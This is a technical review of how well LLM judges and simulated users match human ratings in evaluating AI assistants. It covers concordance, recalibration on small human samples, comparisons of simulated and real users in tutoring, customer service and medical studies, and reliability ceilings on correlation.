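| GPT-4 | 3.67 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 1.30 |
| Claude | 4.13 | 3.03 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.30 | 3.87 | 3.93 | 0.25 |

GPT-4's reported correlation for helpfulness was slightly higher than the other two, but its average scores are by far the furthest from the workers', and GPT-3.5's are the closest. GPT-4's smallest gap, 0.93 for TextDavinci, is 13 times the standard error of the workers' average, so sampling error among the workers can't explain it.

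Lin's concordance coefficient, named after the statistician Lawrence Lin, combines correlation and closeness in one number:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $s_{xy}$ is the covariance, the average product of the two raters' deviations from their own means, and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances. The coefficient equals 1 only if the two raters' scores are identical for every item. The last term in the denominator lowers the coefficient when one rater's scores are shifted relative to the other's, and unequal variances also lower it. The coefficient can never be further from zero than *r*.

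For GPT-4, the covariance with the workers' averages is 0.311, the variances are 0.205 for the workers and 0.487 for GPT-4, and the means differ by 1.297. So

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 \times 0.311}{0.205 + 0.487 + 1.297^2} \approx 0.26$$

| Agent | Pearson | Concordance | Concordance without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Claude | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

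The last column shows concordance after adding a constant to each agent's scores so that its mean equals the workers'. GPT-4's concordance rises to 0.90, so its main error is scoring too low. GPT-3.5's concordance doesn't improve because its mean already matched the workers'. Its main error is scoring the assistants too similarly, within 0.43 of each other, while the workers' averages span 1.08.

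Three points can only illustrate how the measures differ. The calculation above divides by three to get the variances and covariance. Dividing by two, as many statistics programs do, would raise GPT-4's concordance from 0.26 to 0.34. The averages also do not show how closely an agent matches people on individual conversations.

The pattern also doesn't hold for fluency. GPT-4 scored the assistants harshly on helpfulness but not on fluency, where the mean absolute errors are 0.17 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for GPT-3.5, and the concordances are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.46.

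Changes that improve the correlation may move the scores further from the workers'. Averaging the scores of all three models raised every correlation and cut the mean absolute error for helpfulness from 1.30 to 0.14 on GPT-4's conversations. But it hardly changed the error on Claude's conversations (0.60 to 0.59) and more than doubled it on GPT-3.5's (0.25 to 0.57). The Expert persona also improved the correlation, but it raised the helpfulness error on GPT-3.5's conversations from 0.25 to 0.53.

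The mix of personas also affects how high the scores are. When Li and colleagues increased the share of Expert runs from 20 to 80 percent, the average helpfulness score across the three assistants fell from 3.67 to 3.24, further below the workers' average of 3.99. A developer who changes the mix therefore can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

### Close scores in the wrong order

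GPT-3.5 had the smallest error for helpfulness, but it rated Davinci above TextBabbage for both helpfulness and fluency, contrary to the workers' ratings. A developer choosing between these two assistants would have done better with GPT-4, even though its scores were harsh.

These differences need checking against the margins of error. Lee and colleagues give standard errors for the workers, and the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Li and colleagues print a ± figure beside each of GPT-3.5's averages without defining it. The last column is calculated as if those figures were standard errors too.

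| Rater and quality | TextBabbage | Davinci | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, helpfulness | 3.84 ± 0.12 | 3.52 ± 0.13 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5, helpfulness | 3.87 ± 0.11 | 3.93 ± 0.13 | -0.06 | -0.4 |
| Workers, fluency | 3.84 ± 0.12 | 3.22 ± 0.11 | 0.62 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5, fluency | 3.67 ± 0.08 | 3.97 ± 0.06 | -0.30 | -3.0 |

GPT-3.5's reversal on helpfulness is better described as a failure to distinguish the two models, since it is far too small to count as a preference for Davinci. Even the workers' preference for TextBabbage is a little under two standard errors. Lee and colleagues mark that preference as significant in their test, which is hard to reconcile with their reported standard errors.

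The fluency reversal is much more convincing, since both differences are at least three standard errors. But the ± figures may instead describe how much each average varied between repeated runs. If GPT-3.5's averages each cover 30 whole-number scores, as the rounding suggests, an average of 4.47 can't have a standard error below 0.09, yet Li and colleagues report 0.05 for TextDavinci's fluency. If the figures do describe variation between runs, the reversal would probably recur on the same 30 questions, but we would know less about whether it would recur on others.

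Choosing a judge by its error alone can favour one that ignores the conversations. A judge that gave every conversation a 4 would have a mean absolute error of 0.41 on the three helpfulness averages, smaller than Claude's or GPT-4's, but its concordance would be 0 and its correlation undefined.

### When the level matters

Using a pass mark requires scores at the right level. Suppose a developer will release only assistants with an average helpfulness of at least 4. TextDavinci would be the only one of the three to pass on the workers' ratings, and none would pass on GPT-4's.

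An LLM judge with no overall bias can still put many individual answers on the wrong side of a pass mark. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini as a grader of written case solutions for German law exams, which are scored out of 100 with 50 needed to pass. Three people had each graded the same 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The judge's scores correlated with the average human grade at 0.76, and its bias was only -0.01 points. But its scores were typically off by 10.8 points, and its agreement with people on passing or failing, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60.

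Small shifts in scores change pass rates most when many scores are near the pass mark. On a larger set of exams, one model averaged 49.7 points and passed 46 percent of the time, while another averaged 45.9 and passed 30 percent. A judge that was four points too strict could plausibly lower a pass rate by a similar 16 percentage points.

Comparisons with old human data also depend on the level of the scores. If GPT-4 gave a new assistant 3.50 for helpfulness, the assistant would seem slightly worse than Davinci, which the workers rated 3.52. But GPT-4 gave Davinci 2.10, so on GPT-4's scale the new assistant would be much better than Davinci and close to TextDavinci. A fair comparison uses scores from the same judge with the same prompt.

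A harsh judge can be good enough for choosing between two assistants, or two versions of one, because a constant shift in its scores cancels out when it scores both. Nagl and colleagues tried six judges that differed in strictness. Five of them ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as the sixth, their main judge, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97.

An evaluator can measure the size of an improvement even if all its scores are too high or too low by the same amount, but the differences between its scores must match the differences between human scores. The workers rated TextDavinci 1.08 points more helpful than Davinci. The difference was 1.13 points in Claude's ratings, 1.57 in GPT-4's and 0.37 in GPT-3.5's, so Claude's ratings would have given the best estimate of how much users gained.

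Even a choice between two assistants is reliable only if the judge's bias is about the same for both. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored work that people had produced with GPT or Claude models. It gave the GPT work 3.85 on average, against 3.52 from human raters, and the Claude work 3.56, against 3.40. The judge overrated both, but overrated the GPT work by about twice as much, so the gap between them grew from 0.12 to 0.29. If the human raters had slightly preferred the Claude work, the same bias could have reversed the order.

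### Recalibrating on a small human sample

A developer can correct a judge's level without collecting human ratings for everything. People rate a small sample that the judge has also scored, the developer works out a rule for converting the judge's scores into human ones, and the rule then applies to all the judge's other scores. A simple version matches the judge's mean and standard deviation to the human ones:

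$$t(y) = \bar{x} + \frac{s_x}{s_y}\,(y - \bar{y})$$

Because the slope is positive, the conversion preserves the order of the scores and leaves *r* unchanged. On the sample, the means and variances match after conversion, so Lin's coefficient equals *r*. No straight-line conversion with a positive slope can raise it further. Recalibration can therefore correct GPT-4's overly low scores, but it can't put TextBabbage above Davinci in GPT-3.5's ratings.

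In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) recommend using this method with a fixed sample of 32 recorded conversations between strangers who had reported how well the conversation went. They measured how far, on average, the judges' scores would have to move to match the distribution of human scores. This distance was 0.70 without correction, 0.64 after correction with eight randomly chosen conversations, and 0.51 with 32. Choosing the 32 more carefully reduced it to 0.48.

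They then applied the correction to 200 phone-style conversations in which callers booked or changed flights, mostly with AI agents. The average distance between different judges' scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29, so the judges now used much the same scale. But when asked in which of two calls the agent had handled the task better, none of them beat the rule of picking the shorter call, which was right 65 percent of the time. A matching distribution doesn't mean the right conversations get the high scores, since shuffling a judge's scores at random would leave the distribution unchanged.

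The number of ratings needed depends on how much people vary. In HALIE, workers' helpfulness ratings of the same assistant had a standard deviation of about one point. If the judge's scores vary little, 32 workers would be enough to estimate the shift for one assistant with a standard error of about 0.18, and 100 workers would reduce it to 0.10. At HALIE's rate of $5 per worker, those samples would cost $160 and $500. With 32 workers, a shift of 1.30 would be easy to detect, but a difference like the 0.32 between TextBabbage and Davinci would be too small to settle.

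More flexible corrections need more data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution. With 100 paired scores, the linear method reproduced the distribution better, and the two had about the same error on individual items. With 1,500, the network did better on every measure. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression, which is between the two in flexibility and fits any curve that never falls. It reports no average difference between its judges and the medical experts after fitting to 330 human scores. But isotonic regression guarantees this on the data used to fit it, so a fair test needs human ratings that were not used in the fitting.

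A constant correction fails when the judge's bias depends on how good the work is. GPT-4's helpfulness scores were 0.93 too low for TextDavinci, 1.54 too low for TextBabbage and 1.42 too low for Davinci. A developer who had human ratings only for the two weaker assistants would add the average of their gaps, 1.48, to every score. This would raise TextDavinci's score to 5.15, above the scale's maximum of 5. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 models grading essays, found the same kind of problem in some of its essay collections, though it warns that its figures for one collection are probably too high for statistical reasons.

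LLM judges can have a small average bias and still make large errors on individual scores. The judges in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scored only 0.21 points lower than people on average, but their mean absolute error was 0.69. Adding 0.21 to every score could reduce that error to 0.48 at best.

Corrections can also fail on a new kind of assistant. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a correction to one assistant's answers and applied it to four others. They then checked whether the corrected scores matched reference scores on average in a small sample of each assistant's answers. The correction held for three, including a stronger model and one with a different prompt. For the fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average. The reference scores came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the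 experiment tests the method and not how well any judge matches human opinion. For an assistant that fails the check, they recommend fitting a new correction or not reporting an absolute score.

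## Whether conversations with simulated users can stand in for human ones

An evaluation agent replaces people both as the user who asks the questions and as the rater. Recalibration can correct its scores but not the conversations they are based on. Researchers therefore need to test both whether the agent scores a given dialogue as people would and whether its conversations with the assistant resemble human ones.

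An agent can rate dialogues accurately even if its own dialogues don't resemble human ones. Suppose an assistant answers complete questions well but goes wrong when a question leaves something out. An agent that always asks complete questions will see only good answers, and it may rate them quite accurately, but people who leave things out will get worse answers. IQA-EVAL's main experiment compares the agent's ratings of its own dialogues with the workers' ratings of theirs, so it can't show whether a low correlation comes from the ratings or the dialogues.

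Researchers already use simulated users to compare assistants. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 recent models help simulated users with tasks ranging from travel planning to health questions. They also checked whether each simulated user followed its assigned persona and kept to the facts of the task. A simulated user can pass both checks and still ask clearer questions than a real person would.

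### Tutoring and document writing

The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena*, which tests both claims on the same data. It contains 909 conversations between 107 Mechanical Turk workers and nine assistants, from Microsoft's small Phi-3 models to GPT-4o. In 450 of them, the worker picked a maths problem and the assistant acted as tutor. In the other 459, they wrote an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing together. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes, and after each one the worker rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

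GPT-4o then played each worker's part with the same assistant on the same problem or topic, and also rated the resulting conversation. Every human conversation therefore has a simulated counterpart, which solves the pairing problem in IQA-EVAL. The basic prompt described the task and told the model to reason before writing each message. Other prompts added a profile of the worker that GPT-4o had extracted from the real conversation. A full profile covered what the worker knew or wanted and more than 25 habits, such as message length, grammar and responses to suggestions.

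The table gives the correlations between the workers' ratings and the ratings of the simulated conversations. Of the profiles without a separate length limit, it uses the one that worked best over the 27 groups. This profile includes only habits of interaction for tutoring and is the full profile for documents.

| Task and unit | Pairs | Basic prompt (Spearman) | Profile (Spearman) | Profile (Pearson) |
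|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, single dialogue | 427 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Tutoring, assistant and difficulty | 27 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Tutoring, assistant | 9 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Documents, single dialogue | 459 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Documents, assistant and type | 27 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Documents, assistant | 9 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

The study emphasises the results for 27 groups, which average about 16 conversations each. For these groups, profiles raised Spearman's correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. Both gains are statistically significant.

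GPT-4o also rated the human conversations, and over the same 27 groups its ratings correlated with the workers' at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Using simulated conversations instead lowered the correlation by 0.06 for tutoring and 0.19 for document writing. With only 27 groups, the smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

IQA-EVAL, by contrast, found lower agreement on human dialogues than on simulated ones. SimulatorArena used the same unit for both comparisons, which makes it more likely that much of IQA-EVAL's drop came from a change of unit rather than from something peculiar to human dialogues.

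For document writing, the Pearson correlation across assistants was 0.93, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.37. The gap reflects the workers' average ratings, which were 5.92 and 7.45 for the two Phi-3 models and between 8.45 and 8.82 for the other seven assistants. The Pearson correlation depends mostly on the two Phi-3 models, which the simulated users identified as weak. The Spearman correlation also depends on the order of the other seven, and the simulated users were little help in ranking those. Ranking the two Phi-3 models last, in the right order, and the rest at random would give an average Spearman correlation of 0.53.

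*SimulatorArena* nevertheless rates 18 assistants with its best simulated users. In document writing, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for the conversation. The comparison with people gives no reason to trust the order within such a narrow range. Ratings of the finished documents look more useful, since the simulated and human ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 across the nine original assistants.

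### What the profiles contribute

The document task may not need a full profile. When the simulated user was told only to keep its messages within the worker's range of lengths, the correlation over the 27 groups was 0.71, as good as with the full profile. With the basic prompt, simulated writers averaged 124 words per message and the workers averaged 33, so much of the profile's benefit for documents may come from making the model write less. In tutoring, the length limit alone gave a correlation of 0.66, so the other habits in the profile seem to matter more there.

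The profiles also have an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o extracted each one from the same conversation whose rating the profile would help to predict. The profiles include how the worker expresses frustration or enthusiasm, so they could reveal how well that conversation had gone. When researchers evaluate a new assistant, no such conversation exists, and they have to borrow profiles from people who talked with other assistants. SimulatorArena did this for its 18 assistants, but the correlations in the table don't measure how well borrowed profiles work.

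More realistic messages didn't reliably give better ratings, so a developer can't choose a simulated user by how human it sounds. In one test, GPT-4o read a human tutoring conversation and its simulated twin and had to identify the one with a real person. When the simulated user had a profile of writing habits and a length limit, GPT-4o's accuracy was within about 5 percentage points of chance, but the correlation over the 27 groups was only 0.63. When it had the profile of interaction habits instead, accuracy was about 15 points from chance and the correlation was 0.77.

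In *SimulatorArena*, a simulated conversation with a profile cost $0.09 in tutoring and $0.10 in document writing, compared with $5.33 and $6.50 for a human one. But the project also spent about $10,000 collecting human conversations and about $50,000 on model use across all its experiments. Others can reuse its simulated users for the same two tasks, but a new kind of task would need new human conversations, at least to check the results.

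### Simulated customers

The results for customer service are less favourable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models playing the same customers. They used τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an assistant can look up and change flight bookings or shop orders for a customer, who is normally played by a language model. Between them, the people did each of the 165 tasks three times. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

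The simulated customers were more polite than the human ones and gave more information at once. GPT-4o used a politeness marker in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15 percent for people. Only 1 percent of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent for people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant answered a request for a name and postcode with just "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

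Cooperative customers make the assistant's job easier. The assistant completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with human customers and more with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8 percent. It completed fewer with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so the lower success rates don't mean that the models were more realistic.

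An average success rate can hide errors in opposite directions, so the study also compares tasks of similar difficulty. Its measure is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|s_b - h_b|$$

Here $b$ is a difficulty level, $w_b$ is the share of tasks at that level, and $s_b$ and $h_b$ are the success rates with simulated users and with people. An ECE of 10 percentage points means that the two success rates differ by 10 points at a typical level.

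By this measure, the best simulated customers matched people on task outcomes about as closely as different groups of participants matched each other. The groups differed by 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an error of 8.1 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.6 and GPT-5.1 had 17.2.

But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 28th of 31 on the study's overall index, which averages six scores out of 100: four for behaviour, one for task outcomes and one for ratings. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7. Because behaviour makes up two thirds of the index, a model that predicts success rates well can still score badly because of how it behaves. The behaviour scores include how often a customer types a dash, which has little to do with whether the assistant can change a booking. The ECE is the better guide for someone who only wants to know how often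 an assistant will succeed.

Newer models didn't consistently score higher on the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Among OpenAI's models, though, the more capable ones tended to score higher.

A prompt based on these findings didn't fix the problem. In a small test of 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, which was an improvement, but it expressed uncertainty in 13 percent of turns instead of 7, moving further from the human rate of 6 percent. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its ECE rose from 18 to 29 points. SimulatorArena's profiles may have worked better because they described particular people, while this prompt gave every simulated customer the same list of behaviors.

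The study also tests the first claim, about rating a given dialogue, by having GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations as the participants. The model rated how the interaction felt too highly. Its ratings of whether the assistant seemed human-like were 1.11 points too high on average, which is more than half of the scale because there are only three possible answers (no, partially and yes). Its overall ratings were too high by 18 percent of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Its ratings of task success were slightly too low.

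τ-bench automatically counts a conversation as successful if the final bookings or orders match the expected ones, but people often disagree with the result. They rated as successful 71 percent of the conversations that failed this check, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33 percent of those that passed. Even if simulated users produced the same τ-bench success rates as people, a developer would learn little from those rates about whether customers were satisfied.

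### Which people the simulated users resemble

The human side of these comparisons also varies. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They chose the tasks by running each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then taking three tasks from each level of success, from zero successes to five. The simulated success rate was therefore 50 percent by design.

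With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, fairly close to its overall rate in simulation. The overall rates were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

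Some of this error would appear even if the simulated users were perfect. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks selected because they always failed will usually have a higher success rate when anyone tries them again. This effect, called regression to the mean, can account for part of the 30.8 percent on the hardest tasks. It can't account for the 39.0 percent, which is below the participants' overall average, because regression would only move a result toward that average.

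It also can't explain the differences between groups, since every group did tasks from the same pool and Seshadri and colleagues compared them all with the same simulated results.

| Participants | Success rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
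| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between speakers of the two American dialects grew with age, from 8 points among participants under 35 to 19 points among those aged 55 and over, although the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But they compared white speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

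A developer using these simulated users would get roughly the right average for one group of Americans but overestimate the average for another by about 11 points. Giving the simulated customer a name and city from the relevant country didn't reliably help. ECE improved by 7.9 points for India, hardly changed for Nigeria and worsened by 8.6 points for Kenya.

The assistant's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and blamed the assistant alone for 49 percent of the simulated failures but only 24 percent of the human ones. Most failures with human users came from the user, for instance through a misunderstanding. A developer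 who studied only simulated failures would work on the assistant's mistakes and might never see how the assistant handles a confused customer.

### Quiz questions and medical advice

In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues compared IQA-EVAL's simulated user with real users on IQA-EVAL's own task, question answering. The simulated user predicted people's accuracy on quiz questions only moderately well, and no better than the assistant's accuracy when it was given the full question. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, using the human conversations about 237 questions, and tested it on 159 others.

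| Method | Correlation: GPT-4o | Correlation: Llama-3.1-8b | Mean absolute error: GPT-4o | Mean absolute error: Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, full question | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IQA-EVAL's simulated user | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Simulated user trained on human conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Training helped with both assistants, but for Llama-3.1-8b the correlation is only slightly higher than with no simulated user. Chance variation in the human results is probably not the main limit on the correlation, since Chang and colleagues estimate that it would still allow one of about 0.9.

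The untrained simulated users made too few of the mistakes that people make. In ChatBench, many of those mistakes came from what people asked the assistant. The study examined questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly when given the full text, but that people working with it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36 percent of these conversations. Often the person had asked a related but different question, or had left out a number that the problem needed. IQA-EVAL's prompt asks for complete queries, so its conversations probably reveal little about how an assistant handles an incomplete one.

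Medical questions show the same problem on a larger scale. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of ten medical situations. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

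When the three assistants received the full description, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average. People using them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than the control group. Simulated patients using the same assistants reached 60.7 percent, which is closer to the human result than the assistants' own score but still far above it.

The simulated patients also did not show which situations people would find hard. Bean and colleagues fitted lines predicting people's accuracy in each situation from the simulated patients' accuracy. With a slope of 1, a 10-point difference between two situations in simulation would predict a 10-point difference among people. The slopes for the three assistants were -0.01, -0.17 and -0.01 for naming a relevant condition, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the right kind of care.

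These slopes are imprecise because each comes from only ten situations. The slopes for choosing care would also be below 1 even if the simulated patients had ranked the situations correctly, because their scores were nearly always 0 or 100 percent and people's scores were less extreme. That doesn't explain why the slopes for naming conditions are so close to zero.

The researchers read 30 of the human conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the assistant needed. Even when an assistant suggested a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. So the simulated users have to reproduce both the incomplete opening messages and the failure to use the assistant's suggestions.

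### Why the studies disagree

Averaging explains some of the disagreement. SimulatorArena's correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 are for groups of conversations, and they fall to 0.36 and 0.33 for single dialogues. So even the most favourable study doesn't show that a simulated user can predict how one person's conversation will go. But averaging can't explain the medical result, because each human score there covers about 60 responses, nearly four times as many as in SimulatorArena's groups, and the relation was still weak or absent.

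A bigger difference is that SimulatorArena's averages vary by assistant, while those in ChatBench and the medical study vary by question. Some of SimulatorArena's nine assistants are far worse than others, and a simulated user does well if it exposes the bad ones. ChatBench and the medical study keep the assistant fixed and test how well simulated users predict which questions people will get right with its help. Which ones people get right depends on what they misunderstand or forget to mention, and simulated users reproduce this badly. The two customer-service studies each had people talk with only one assistant. Their results are compatible with SimulatorArena's because they don't show whether simulated customers would rank several assistants correctly.

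The studies also measure different things. For ratings, Zhou and colleagues measured score agreement, while SimulatorArena measured correlation. SimulatorArena's results were less impressive when it measured something closer to the other studies, namely whether the simulated student got the right final answer whenever the real one did. It used an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over right and wrong answers. The best profile scored 0.67. Random guessing with the right overall share of correct answers would score about 0.5, and perfect agreement would score 1.

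The effect of the task itself is harder to judge, because no study changes the task and keeps everything else the same. Simulated users probably do worst when people have to work out what the assistant needs to know, as patients do with their symptoms. A multiple-choice quiz should make this easier, since the question and options are on the screen, but ChatBench's participants still left things out.

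## How disagreement among people limits the correlation

Two people who rate the same dialogue often give it different scores, and a judge can't match both. The more their ratings differ, the lower even a good judge's correlation with them will be.

Reliability is the extent to which ratings would stay the same if the same people, or other people, rated the same answers again. Statisticians usually treat each rating as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as the true scores' share of the variance in the ratings. It runs from 0, when the ratings are all error, to 1. The true score is the average that a very large number of similar raters would give, so it can be wrong if people generally mistake confident errors for help.

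Random error makes both sets of scores more spread out without making them move together any more than before. This increases the denominator of *r* but not the numerator. If $R_h$ is the reliability of the human ratings and $R_j$ that of the judge's scores, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_j}$$

This reduction is called attenuation, and the formula assumes that errors in the human ratings are unrelated to errors in the judge's scores. Suppose the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.9. A judge with a true correlation of 1 would then have an observed *r* of $\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.67. A judge with an observed *r* of 0.5 would have a true correlation of about 0.75.

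A human reliability of 0.5 is realistic, since single raters in Han and colleagues' study of teacher interviews had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that the same LLM judge also often gives different scores on different runs. But a developer can run a judge many times and average the scores, as Li and colleagues did, so human reliability usually limits the correlation more.

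### Averaging several raters

Averaging several people's ratings raises reliability because their random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ raters from that of a single rater, $R_1$:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.5, the highest correlations a judge could reach are as follows.

| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Ceiling, judge without error | Ceiling, judge reliability 0.9 |
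|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Most of the gain in correlation from adding raters comes from the first few. A judge could therefore seem to improve from 0.67 to 0.82 between two studies only because the second used three raters per dialogue.

Real ratings behave much as the formula predicts. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries, and three experts rated each one from 1 to 5. Elangovan and colleagues compared these ratings with those of an LLM judge, Mistral Large 2. For relevance, the judge's Spearman correlation was 0.54 with the median of the three experts and 0.42 with a single expert. Narayanan estimates the reliability of the relevance ratings at 0.453 for one expert and 0.713 for three. With these values, the formula predicts a fall from 0.54 to 0.43.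 For coherence, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.48, and the formula predicts 0.47. The match is closer than one could expect, since the formula is for averages and Pearson correlations, while this comparison used medians and Spearman correlations.

### Estimating the ceiling

When several people have rated each item, the spread of their ratings is enough to estimate the ceiling. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, does this with

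$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{s_{\bar{x}}^2}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of people who rated item $i$, $s_i^2$ is the variance of their ratings, and $s_{\bar{x}}^2$ is the variance of the items' average ratings. The fraction is the share of variance in the averages that comes from disagreement among raters. The formula works even if the number of raters or the amount of disagreement varies between items. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items and at least three ratings for each.

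The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between the average ratings of two similar groups of people. Cumlin tested this by randomly splitting the raters of four datasets in half. The predicted and measured correlations agreed to within 0.01 for films, music and one set of speech recordings. For a second set of speech recordings, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the measured correlation was 0.30.

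Cumlin also shows how to use the ceiling, with a model that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech.

| Recordings | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Correlation divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

The model's correlation with human ratings is lowest on recordings with bursts of distortion. People's ratings of those recordings are also less reliable, which lowers the highest correlation the model could reach. This explains only part of the drop, because the model reaches just 56 percent of that maximum.

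Ceilings are high when the items differ a lot. In *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, Pieper and Voran (2026) derive the same limit and apply it to 18 tests of speech, image and video quality on five-point scales. Their published variances give ceilings from 0.86 to 0.99. But they chose tests with recordings that ranged from very bad to excellent, and current assistants are much more alike. Ratings of the same recording had an average variance of 0.64. With three such ratings per item, the ceiling is 0.91 if the items' true scores have a variance of 1, and 0.56 if they have a variance of 0.1. Range restriction therefore lowers the ceiling too, even if people rate just as carefully.

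The ceiling on the correlation also depends on how the human ratings are grouped. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares an LLM judge with workers from several hundred occupations. Averaging the workers' ratings by occupation gave a reliability of only 0.093, which limits the correlation to about 0.30. Averaging by job family gave a reliability of 0.731, which raises the limit to about 0.85.

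Correcting a correlation for noise is risky when reliability is as low as 0.093. The study's margin of error implies a ceiling anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40, so correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 could give anything from 0.62 to an impossible 1.8. According to the study, its ceiling also depends on assumptions and isn't a universal limit.

### One rating per dialogue

None of these methods works on HALIE's ratings, because each quiz has only one rating per quality, from the worker who took it. The worker could have rated the assistant again a week later, but might have remembered the first rating. Other people could rate the assistant from the transcripts, but they wouldn't have had the worker's experience of using it.

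The ceiling for single helpfulness ratings is somewhere between 0.41 and 1, and HALIE's data can't narrow that range. The ceiling would be 1 if all the variation in ratings among workers with the same assistant came from real differences in their experiences, but if that variation were all random error, it would be 0.41, the same as the correlation of the imaginary judge that knows only the assistant.

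For datasets without repeated ratings, Pieper and Voran suggest using the average variance from other tests or estimating it with a simple statistical model of how people use a rating scale. Both methods give a ceiling of about 0.7 on the correlation for HALIE. This is only a guess, because rating a recording is very different from rating one's own attempt at a quiz.

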